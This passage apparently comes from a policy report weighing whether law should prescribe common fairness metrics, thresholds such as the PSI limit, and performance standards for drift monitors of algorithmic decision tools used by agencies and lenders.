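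### Should the law prescribe metrics?

Supporters of common metrics can point to Amsterdam, where non-Dutch applicants fared worse on three fairness measures and Dutch applicants fared worse on a fourth. A provider that can choose its measure after seeing the results can pick the one that makes its tool look fairest. A regulator that receives a rate ratio from one company and an error-rate gap from another cannot tell which tool treats people more equally. Common metrics would also help small agencies that have no statistician.

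The case for leaving the choice of metrics open is that the same figure means different things in different settings. A hospital may care most about missed illnesses and a benefits agency about wrongful refusals, which a lender cannot directly count. Fixed thresholds are even harder to defend. The customary PSI limit of 0.1, for example, is too low for a small office and too high for the benefits agency. Few validated methods exist, so a binding list written now could keep weak ones in law for years.

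The strong arguments against fixed thresholds do not justify letting organisations choose everything they report. A regulator could require every organisation to report counts of applications, approvals, failures and reviewed errors in the same form, broken down by model version and, where the law allows, by group. Organisations could then add measures suited to their own use, which they would choose and explain in advance.

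Regulators could also prescribe how well a monitor must perform instead of which statistic it uses. For any group with 200 cases a day, a rule might require the monitor to detect a ten-point fall in the approval rate within five days on average, with no more than one false alarm a year. The agency's daily chart for group B would meet that standard, and so would a well-tuned CUSUM. Inspectors could test either one by adding such a fall to old records. Smaller groups would need longer time limits, and a similar rule for accuracy would have to allow for the time it takes to obtain labels. The Commission could include fields for these figures in its 2027 template without requiring a particular method.
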